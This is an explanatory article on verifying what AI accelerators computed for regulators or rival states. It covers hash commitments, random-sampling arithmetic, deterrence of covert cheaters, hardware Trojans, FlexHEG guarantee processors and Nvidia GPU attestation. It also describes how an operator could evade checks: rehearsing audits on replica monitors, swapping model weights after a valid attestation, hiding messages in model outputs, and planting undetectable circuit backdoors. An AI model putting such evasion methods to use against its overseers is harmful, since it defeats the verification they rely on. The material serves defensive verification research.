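# Verifying AI computation on accelerators that cannot be trusted

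## Checking computation on chips the verifier does not trust

AI compute verification means checking what a set of AI chips computed without trusting the chips or whoever runs them. Suppose a company declares that its cluster of 5,000 AI chips spent the past month only answering user requests with a model that a regulator had approved. The regulator wants to know whether this is true. The company could have used some of the chips to train a new model, or answered some requests with a different model. Visiting the building would not settle the question, because the same chips can do all of these jobs.

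In this example, the company is the prover, the party that operates the hardware and makes claims about it, and the regulator is the verifier. The company's declaration is its statement of which jobs ran, on which machines and when. The company's logs are weak evidence for the declaration because the company controls the software that writes them. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the company cannot easily forge, and a way to check it that takes much less computation than repeating a month of work.

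### The hardware and the work

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, together with its attached memory. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The attached memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sits in stacks next to the processor and holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with the intermediate results of the current calculation. A server houses several accelerators and an ordinary processor, the host CPU, that feeds them work. A cluster joins many servers with fast networks so that they can share one job, which is often necessary. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring training, that a large model has too many weights for the HBM of one device, so engineers split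 the weights into shards and put one on each chip.

North-south traffic runs between the data centre and the outside world and includes users' requests and the model's answers. East-west traffic runs among the machines inside and includes the partial results that accelerators pass to one another. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that east-west links are expensive for a verifier to monitor because they carry far more data and tolerate little delay. East-west traffic is also mostly arrays of numbers that mean little without a record of the text behind them, which the north-south links carry.

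To answer a request, the cluster runs forward passes. In each pass, the input goes through the model's layers once to produce a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of one. The system repeats the pass for each further token. A training step also begins with a forward pass, but the software then compares the output with a target, works backwards to find how each weight should change (the gradient), and updates the weights. Unlike answering requests, training changes the weights at every step, and the accelerators must exchange gradients to keep their copies and shards consistent.

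Engineers write AI code in a high-level language such as Python, and a compiler translates it into kernels, which are short programs in the accelerator's machine instructions. The host CPU loads the kernels onto the accelerator and starts them. What the chip executes therefore depends on the compiler, the drivers and the chip's firmware, as well as the source code a company might show an inspector.

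*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a very small-scale test of the opening case, using one Nvidia H200 GPU. The verifier had the operator's declaration, a recording of the electric current the GPU drew, and earlier recordings of permitted work. The operator controlled all the software on the GPU and could disguise training as something else, but could not touch the current probe. The experiment did not include an operator who tunes the disguise against the verifier's detector, as a determined cheat would.

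### Who distrusts whom

In the mildest setting, a customer rents machines from a cloud host and fears that the host will read confidential data or save money by doing less than the contract requires. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese et al.) addresses an early, simple form of this problem in storage. It lets customers test whether a server still holds their file, without downloading it, by asking for proof about randomly chosen blocks. Hosts risk losing their reputation and the contract if they cheat, and few customers expect them to tamper with the chips. Attestation, in which a chip signs a report about its own state, is used mainly in this setting.

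A laboratory may also distrust its own servers. Here the owner wants the true answer, but an intruder or a disloyal employee may control the software. The laboratory can rely on its guards and wiring, and has no reason to hide its records from itself. It mostly worries about information leaving the building. Watching every link is not enough to prevent this, because an attacker can hide messages inside ordinary-looking model outputs, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out.

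When the prover and verifier are rival states, neither trusts the other. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break an agreement undetected, and the verifier is a similar coalition that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Neither side will accept the other's chips, and the prover sees a monitoring device that satisfies the verifier as a spying device. Domestic regulation is easier. Shavit observes that regulators can fine and prosecute firms, and already require them to keep records, such as records of financial transactions.

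In 2025 and 2026, demand for such verification comes largely from researchers and advisers preparing for agreements that states might one day want. A June 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, lists three uses for it: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting a compliant party show that it complies. The brief presents the view of independent scientists and does not commit the UN. It reports that experts disagree widely on whether mechanisms built into chips could work between states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China would check each other. They concluded that most of the technical options needed years of research,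 but that physical inspections could often replace them.

### Four questions

"Is the declaration true?" turns out to be several questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review, separate four:

1. Is the declaration accurate? In the example, did the approved model really produce the recorded answers?
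2. Is the declared work allowed? A company might honestly declare that it trained on forbidden biological data and hope that nobody notices.
3. Is there undeclared work on the chips that the verifier knows about, such as training at night?
4. Are there chips that the verifier does not know about?

A verifier needs good answers to all four questions. Baker and colleagues reason that a prover who wants to break the rules will do so on the question where they are least likely to be caught, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, perfectly checking every declared answer would help little if half of the chips' working hours were undeclared. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might also spread small violations over several questions.

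The methods described here cannot answer the fourth question, because no sensor in a known data centre can detect an unknown one. Finding unknown data centres requires chip supply-chain controls, inspections, informants or intelligence work. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to large violations, those using thousands of high-end chips over several months, partly because a small job can fall within the margin of error of some measurements.

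### Capture, commitment, challenge, check

Most proposals for the first and third questions share a procedure, which Cankaya's draft illustrates with one user request. The request enters the monitored machines and the answer leaves them over the same network link. A network tap, a device that copies all traffic on the link, captures both without identifying which bytes belong to which request.

The next step is commitment, in which the tap applies a cryptographic hash function to turn any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. The company keeps the data and the verifier receives only the hash. If the company later alters a record, it will no longer match the hash. The hash also hides the data, except that a verifier who suspects a record is one of a few possibilities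 could hash each of them and compare. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) prevents this with a salt, a secret random value hashed together with the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing in this way to all the information that enters or leaves a data centre by wire.

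Weeks later the verifier issues a challenge by picking some of the hashes at random. The company must then bring the matching data into an isolated facility, with a manifest that links each stretch of traffic to its request and the model that answered it. Computers in the facility hash the data again and compare the hashes. They then replay the recorded request on the declared model to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Under Cankaya's rules, a company fails if it cannot produce the data or if the hashes do not match. If replay gives a different answer, the two sides must investigate, since the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Each side supplies some of the facility's computers. If those computers give different results, the two sides also investigate, and no result leaves the facility. This is a design, which Cankaya published to attract corrections.

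### How many checks are enough

Random checks work because a few of them suffice to expose a moderate amount of cheating. Let *p* be the share of records that are false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

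| Share of false records | Number of checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 460 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

For small *p*, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/*p* checks, so a fraud affecting a tenth as many records takes ten times as many checks. This number does not depend on the total number of records. Three hundred checks work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand with the same *p*, which makes sampling attractive for large clusters. Ateniese et al. give the 460-check figure for a file of a million blocks. They also show that a verifier who never draws the same block twice does slightly better than the simple formula predicts.

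Random checks almost always miss very small frauds. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding a false one. Whether that matters depends on how much work a record covers, since a company might put a great deal of computation into a few records. A sensible verifier would sample records in proportion to the chip-hours behind them. Then *p* is the false share of the computing time, and 1% in the example equals 50 accelerators running around the clock.

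Shavit applies the same reasoning to chip inspections. In this design, each chip occasionally saves a hash of the weights in its memory, and Shavit replaces *p* with the share of chips that took part in a forbidden training run, multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a hash during the period. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) within 30 days with 90% probability would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Catching a run about 30 times larger would take 771, because it occupies more chips for longer.

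The arithmetic rests on three assumptions, and a prover will attack the weakest. The first is that the prover cannot predict the sample. A prover that knew which records the verifier would draw could keep those accurate and falsify the rest. Ateniese et al. therefore generate a fresh random key for each challenge, and the prover must commit to its records before the draw. If the prover suspects the verifier of choosing records to learn the secrets in them, the two can generate the random number jointly. Cankaya et al. include a coin-flip protocol for such purposes.

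The records must also be complete. If the company trained a model at night and kept no record of it, the verifier could not discover this by drawing more records, because each one would be genuine. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* lists omitted records among the attacks that only outside evidence can expose. This evidence might come from a tap that captures all the traffic, or from an account of how the company used the chips' time.

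Last, the check must reliably detect false records. If it detects them only half the time, the effective *p* is halved, and when 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. If the company has found a forgery that always passes, the chance is zero however many records are sampled.

### Why imperfect detection can deter

A 95% chance of detection still lets a cheating prover escape one time in twenty, and smaller frauds are more likely to go undetected. Whether this is good enough depends on what the prover stands to lose. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, supplied the model of the prover that most of this literature uses. Cryptographers had mainly studied two kinds of adversary: one who follows the rules but tries to learn more than he should, and one who will do anything at all. Protection against the first is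 fast but weak, and protection against the second is strong but often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell added a covert adversary between these two, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this was a fair description of much conduct in business and diplomacy.

Their definition sets a deterrence factor, ε, and requires that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This probability applies to each attempt, so if ε is 1/2, someone who cheats in one run out of a hundred has at least a 1/2 chance of being caught in that run. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10. An attempt that escapes detection can still succeed and cause real harm.

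If the company gains *G* from an undetected false record, loses *R* if the verifier finds it, and faces a detection probability *d*, cheating brings it (1 − *d*)*G* − *dR* on average. Cheating is no longer profitable once *d* reaches *G*/(*G* + *R*). *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* works through the consequences for a risk-neutral cheat. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, and with 5% it must be nineteen times. By the same formula, at 95% a penalty of one nineteenth of the gain is enough. These figures assume that the company cannot rehearse the audit in secret and present only the attempt that went well. With five hidden tries at 10% each, it is caught only if all five are detected, so the penalty must be 99,999 times the gain.

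The verifier's chance of catching a cheating prover grows over time. Cankaya remarks that a single failure ends a covert attack, whereas an open attacker can try as often as he likes. If monthly audits are independent and each has a 10% chance of detecting cheating, the chance that at least one succeeds over a year of continuous cheating is 72%. The verifier can also reanalyse old records, so the prover has to worry about software that does not exist yet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this point about stored logs.

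The model fits some opponents badly. A state that is about to leave an agreement no longer fears exposure, and a thief who needs to copy an AI model's weights only once may accept being found out. Cankaya also notes that a prover can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, practise on it, and use only the attacks that worked every time. The audits are not independent against such an attack, so the yearly figure of 72% does not apply.

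Deterrence also requires a verdict that a cheat cannot explain away. Accelerators do arithmetic in parallel and at low precision, so the same request can give slightly different results when repeated. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* treats this apparent noise as a source of plausible deniability, because a prover whose record fails the check can blame the hardware, sometimes correctly. If one honest record in a thousand fails by accident, 300 checks of an honest company will raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Treating every alarm as a breach will wreck the agreement, but ignoring alarms lets a cheat keep blaming the hardware. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not specify the steps.

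## Why a chip's own report does not prove what it ran

The easiest evidence to get of what an accelerator computed would be a record that the accelerator produces. Chips already keep counters and logs, and some can sign a report about their firmware and settings. But anyone who can change what a chip does can often also change what it records, and they can do so at several points between the source code and the circuits.

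### One multiplication, from code to circuits

Take one line of Python that multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. Each entry of C combines one row of A with one column of B:

*c*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ *b*ₖⱼ.

Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The source code only names the operation. An inspector who reads it learns what the programmer meant to compute, but not whether the company built its program from that code. To find out, the inspector could recompile the code and compare the result with the program on the machine.

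That comparison relies on the compiler, which divides the tables into blocks that fit the chip's fastest memory and sets the number format and the order of the additions. Even without tampering, these choices can change the last digits of C, because the chip rounds intermediate results. A malicious compiler could also add instructions that appear nowhere in the source. An inspector can translate the finished kernel back into readable instructions, but the result is long and looks little like the original line.

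The host CPU controls the accelerator through a program called the driver, which also specifies where A and B sit in memory. A modified driver could load another kernel, use another model's weights, or run a second job while the accelerator would otherwise be idle. The inspector can examine the driver file on disk, but it is harder to tell whether the machine is running that file, because the prover controls the operating system that reports this.

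Several components of an accelerator have their own firmware, the built-in code below the driver that runs a device's lower-level functions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that a device with secure boot runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, though physical tampering can defeat the signature check on devices without extra protection. The signature also shows only who approved the firmware, and auditors would still struggle to confirm what the firmware does on a proprietary chip.

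Finally, the circuits multiply and add to produce C. A defect or a deliberate change could make C wrong for certain inputs. It could also make the chip do something else, such as keep a copy of B, while leaving C correct, so checking C would not reveal it. The inspector sees a sealed package, which in the case of Nvidia's H100 contains about 80 billion transistors.

### The argument in premises

The case against relying on the chip's own report has three premises:

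1. A report is only as reliable as the component that produces it, and that component depends on every layer beneath it.
2. Reading the source code does not inspect the compiler, driver, firmware or circuits.
3. No available inspection can show that all of these layers are free of hidden functions.

A chip's report alone cannot settle a verifier's doubts about that chip. The report may still be true, and a verifier with good reason to trust the manufacturer can give it some weight. How much weight it deserves depends largely on who could have altered the hardware or software. A company that buys its accelerators can easily alter its own drivers, but it would need help from the manufacturer or the factory to alter the circuits. A government with its own chip industry might get that help.

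Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" is the classic support for the second premise. It describes a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor when it compiles the password-checking program. The compiler also recognises its own source code and passes the trick on to each new version of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source, so anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong. Recompiling both will not remove the backdoor. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however carefully, cannot protect a user from untrusted code, and he expected such tricks to be harder to find at lower levels of the system.

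In 2005 David A. Wheeler proposed a partial remedy, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler of independent origin, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process is repeatable, the output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The method works as long as the two compilers haven't been tampered with in the same way, but it does not examine the processor that runs them.

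### Hidden functions in silicon

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. Most firms that design chips send their design files to another company's factory, called a foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that an intruder who intercepts the files, or a single foundry employee with access to them, could alter the design. No software update can remove the change. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the Trojan risk mostly in the early stages of design and manufacture.

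The evidence for this threat comes from laboratories. According to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity Integrity of Hardware Supply Chains*, nobody has conclusively documented a hardware Trojan in practical use. A regulator checking a domestic company could reasonably give the risk low priority. Rival states would find that harder, because each would expect the other to use its best methods on this kind of target.

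Testing cannot rule out a Trojan because a designer can make it stay inactive until a rare input arrives. If one particular 64-bit number activates it, a tester who tries a billion random numbers a second would need about 585 years, on average, to hit that number. The trigger could also be a sequence of inputs, which would take far longer to find.

Engineers can instead analyse the design mathematically before manufacture, but they usually check whether the chip does what its specification requires. Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware Trojans and the Problem of Trust in Integrated Circuits* notes that this gives little confidence that the chip does nothing else. It describes a 2015 conference challenge in which engineers tried to introduce bugs that a high-quality set of formal checks would miss, which proved relatively easy when they changed the design maliciously.

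Methods for checking a chip's security are even weaker for AI accelerators than for other chips. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) found that design-stage checks scale poorly and generally cannot cover combinations of attacks. Tests on finished chips run at full speed but reveal little of what happens inside. The paper also found no comprehensive standard platform for testing the security of these chips. Most research is on GPUs, with much less on TPUs and newer designs.

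A laboratory can image a chip's circuits with an electron microscope and use software to compare the images with the design. But it has to grind or etch the chip away to take the images, so it can't check the chips that go into service this way. Dorschel and colleagues note that nondestructive methods either need a particle accelerator as their light source or show too little detail.

Destroying samples might still be acceptable. If a foundry puts the same Trojan into every chip, one good sample could expose it, and if only some chips carry it, the verifier can use the same sampling arithmetic as for false records. Both methods work only if the Trojan is visible in the images. Dorschel and colleagues tested this on public images of four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre manufacturing generations. Designers assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits called cells. In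 all four generations, the team found cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same in the images. In most such pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The newest library, at 28 nanometres, had markedly more of these pairs. To show that this matters, the team took a small open-source processor and designed a backdoor for it that inspection with such images would miss.

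The team notes that the result applies only to these images and this way of processing them. Microscopy that also shows how the manufacturer chemically treated the silicon could separate some of the lookalike cells, though doing this across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. The team did not test whether electrical measurements would find the backdoor. The result also helps defenders, since a designer who knows which cells look alike can leave them out with little drawback. But the team considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, and believes that no practical defence exists against a foundry free to alter the chip without restriction. Today's leading accelerators are also made with much finer processes than any of the four studied.

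Designers can also arrange the circuits to leave a foundry little room to tamper with them. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested the defences available at the time against four Trojans, using more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs. Every defence left the chips vulnerable, and some gave no protection.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, assesses checks at both the design and fabrication stages and similarly concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite it in defence of their own design and list some of the attacks it covers: malicious circuit blocks bought from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and the substitution of a different chip inside the package. Ilhan and colleagues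 are less pessimistic than this citation may suggest. They recommend layering several checks, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm, and having neutral third parties verify the hardware. They also want trust in hardware to be measurable, which would help a verifier decide how much to rely on a chip's report but would not prove that the chip has no hidden function.

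### What arms control learned

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades earlier. To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, an inspector can measure the radiation it gives off, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed box that holds a detector and a computer and shows only "yes" or "no". Both sides have to trust the same electronics, because the host must be sure that the box leaks nothing else and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show "yes".

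American laboratories built several such systems. Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) analysed gamma rays on a purpose-built computer, kept simple so that others could inspect it. Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) compared an object's gamma rays with a stored template from an object already accepted as genuine. Both systems worked, but it was much harder to convince two rival governments that a particular device contained only what its designers described. No treaty has yet relied on either system to confirm a warhead.

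Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* says that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and failed. Cankaya's later system overview narrows this to a failure to build anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Both texts quote a review that identified "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. The narrower claim is more useful because it suggests that two rivals might come to trust a chip if it is simple enough. The failures are also weak evidence that the task is impossible, since governments had political as well as technical reasons for avoiding warhead inspections.

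### A guarantee processor, or no shared chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the accelerator untrusted and putting a more trustworthy chip next to it, a design it calls FlexHEG. This second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and everything it connects to, reads the data and instructions that pass in both directions, and signs statements about them. A company could combine statements from many chips to show that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips and erases the signing keys if anyone tampers with it. The guarantee processor could also block forbidden jobs, which a device that only records traffic cannot do.

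The guarantee processor answers the objection to the accelerator's own report, because the report now comes from a different component. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits in the accelerator's data path, and its findings do not depend on how the accelerator works inside. But the premises about hidden layers now apply to the guarantee processor. Its proponents would make the design open source and let all parties monitor the supply chain until they were satisfied. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

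Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to chips that two rival states would both trust. Cankaya proposes instead that each side bring processors it trusts and have them check one another's output. The two sides would jointly inspect only simple parts without logic, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, but estimates that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. That includes 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. If a manufacturer had started in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. These estimates are rough, and slower growth in the number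 of installed chips would lengthen them. Cankaya requires a system that the parties can deploy in weeks or months using parts already on the market, but nobody has yet met that requirement. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their network device in software and say that it still needs empirical testing.

An open guarantee processor is easier to examine than a proprietary GPU, because its designers could publish every circuit and leave out the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found. But it is hard to show that the foundry made the published design and nothing else. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that a verifiable chip supply chain is within reach, and points to existing research on each part of the problem. If that is right, FlexHEG would become much more attractive, though this research, while promising, has not yet produced a chip that two rival governments have accepted.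 The arms-control record also favours very simple chips, whereas Petrie and colleagues would ideally use a general-purpose processor, which has to keep up with an accelerator's traffic.

Cankaya's glass splitters are far easier to inspect. But a splitter only copies a signal, and each side still needs processors to interpret it. Cankaya concedes that it is difficult to secure even a processor that only one side relies on, and that hardening the supply chain for the electronics that turn light into bits takes years. With this design, though, neither side has to convince the other to trust its processors.

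**Retrofitting.** Cankaya's system is meant for existing data centres and would ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. FlexHEG can also be retrofitted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server, or replacing the card that connects the machine to the network. Retrofitting would make FlexHEG available sooner, with less help from the manufacturer. However, the guarantee processor would be easier to separate from the accelerator, and a sophisticated operator might feed false data to a device that reads memory through a slot. Another proposal, monitoring inside the memory package, would be harder to bypass but needs new hardware.

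For an agreement between rival states in the next few years, Cankaya's argument is stronger, mainly because of timing. FlexHEG has advantages that could matter later. Its enclosure travels with the chip, whereas Cankaya's system depends on a building under continuous physical monitoring. FlexHEG could also enforce promises about future use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect its most distinctive advantages to be in international governance, where Cankaya thinks shared trust is least attainable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees with them and recommends enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. For near-term domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, it recommends the counters already on chips.

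The two programmes can coexist. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* calls for open, publicly backed research on verification hardware. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add another layer of defence to their system, but they object to delaying an agreement until such hardware is available, or relying on it alone.

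## Trusted execution and attestation on AI accelerators

Guarantee processors are still proposals, but manufacturers already sell accelerators that can sign a report about their own state. They built this feature for cloud customers who want to process private data on someone else's machines. A verifier could ask for the same reports, though they support less of a company's declaration than they might seem to.

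The feature relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. As Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. In the opening example, the company runs the chips and controls the data, so the regulator has to rely on the manufacturer.

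### From a fused secret to a signed report

Attestation uses digital signatures. A device signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this device signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

Nvidia first offered this protection for GPUs, under the name confidential computing, with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest from patents, open-source drivers and messages that they intercepted on an H100 server. They could not look inside the GPU's firmware, so they had to infer some details, such as which of its security processors does which job. In their account, attestation works like this:

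1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique to that chip and nobody can change it later. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it first runs code that is fixed in the silicon, and secure boot then admits only signed firmware. The GPU also measures its firmware and configuration, which means that it computes a hash of each component.
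3. The GPU combines the fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key. The GPU uses its fused identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. Checking software, which in a cloud runs on the customer's side, collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
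5. The checking software sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the GPU must include in its report. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe this step. It stops an operator from passing off an old report as a new one.
6. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. The report holds 64 records, which contain hashes of measured components, and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
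7. The checking software downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks the signature on them, and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
8. If everything matches, the customer can set the GPU to ready and send it confidential work.

Session keys protect messages between the CPU and the GPU, but accounts differ on when they become available. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the GPU releases them only after the certificate chain passes. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU agree on a master secret during start-up and derive all the session keys from it, 44 on an H100. Either way, customers can withhold the keys to their own data and models until the check succeeds. Schambach and colleagues built a service that releases those keys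 only after this check and a check of the application both succeed.

Nvidia issues the GPU's identity, keeps the list of revoked certificates and supplies the reference values. A successful check therefore shows that the GPU matches Nvidia's own description of it.

### Joining the CPU and the GPU

Nvidia's GPU protection requires a TEE on the server's CPU, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These TEEs protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read everything inside them. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

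The CPU signs its own report. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential programs across many servers, this report covers the firmware, operating system, initial files and user programs, which the CPU's security processor measures before the virtual machine starts. C8s treats the CPU as the anchor and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report. The CPU's part identifies the software that sends work to the GPU, and the GPU's part shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode.

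The two chips exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer that the untrusted host can also read. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it.

Sources disagree on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *C8s* describes confidential mode as extending encryption to that memory. Asad and Grunseid also write that data stay encrypted there, but their detailed list of encrypted paths includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and the NVLink connections between GPUs. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them. They write that a firewall keeps the host out and that the chip's dense packaging makes the memory hard to probe without destroying the chip.

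Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall by reading the H100's control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

They also found weaknesses in the messages between the CPU and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands but leaves much of their metadata readable. An attacker who controls the host could see when commands are sent and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. This matters to a verifier even if no secret leaks, because a dropped command could change what the GPU computes. The team could not assess the path that carries model weights and kernels, because Nvidia's software for it is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

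Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, differ most when a job needs several GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives one customer all the GPUs attached to a server. It encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic too.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which includes tests on Blackwell B300 GPUs, reports that an operator can now divide a server's GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different customer. The groups share the NVLink switches. The customer can verify the CPU's evidence, the GPU's mode and the general health of the connection, but the attestation does not yet cover the software that manages the switches, its settings, or the routing tables that determine where data goes.

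Engineers also want to let GPUs read protected CPU memory directly, which would remove the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues report that neither generation supports this yet, citing the release notes for Nvidia's version 590 driver. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for the encrypted PCIe link that direct access requires.

### What a valid report proves

A valid GPU report proves that someone holding a key certified by Nvidia signed the fresh nonce together with hashes that match Nvidia's reference values. If the key is still secret and the measuring code works properly, then a genuine Nvidia GPU started with that firmware and configuration. The CPU's report supports a similar conclusion about the software the virtual machine started with.

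The attestation report does not show that later calculations followed the code. Inferring that they did requires assuming that the circuits carry out each instruction correctly. The report also does not show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. The location would matter to a regulator whose declaration lists particular buildings.

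Suppose that one multiplier in an accelerator has a fault. It returns 8 instead of 10 when it multiplies 5 by 2, and every other product is correct. The GPU starts with approved firmware, all the hashes match, and it signs the nonce with a valid key. The program then calculates one entry of a table from the row (3, 5) and the column (7, 2):

3 × 7 + 5 × 2 = 31.

The chip calculates 21 + 8 and returns 29. The encrypted connection's integrity check passes because it only verifies that the number did not change on the way to the CPU. A second attestation report would also be valid, because no step in attestation measures the multiplier. An attacker could use a hardware Trojan to produce the same result deliberately. To find the error, someone has to repeat the calculation on hardware without the fault.

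A working chip can also produce a valid report when the company's declaration is false. The company could start the approved software, pass the check, and then load the weights of a different model. Nvidia's reference values cover firmware and configuration, not the choice of model. The CPU's start-up measurement would cover the weights only if they were part of the initial files.

Software inside the virtual machine can narrow this gap. In *ENCLAVEX*, an added operating system component hashes the running application and sends the hash to a service that compares it with the customer's policy. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes attesting properties of large generative models with Intel TDX and an H100. It assumes the GPU hardware is trustworthy and excludes attackers who physically swap one GPU for another.

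### Workload certificates

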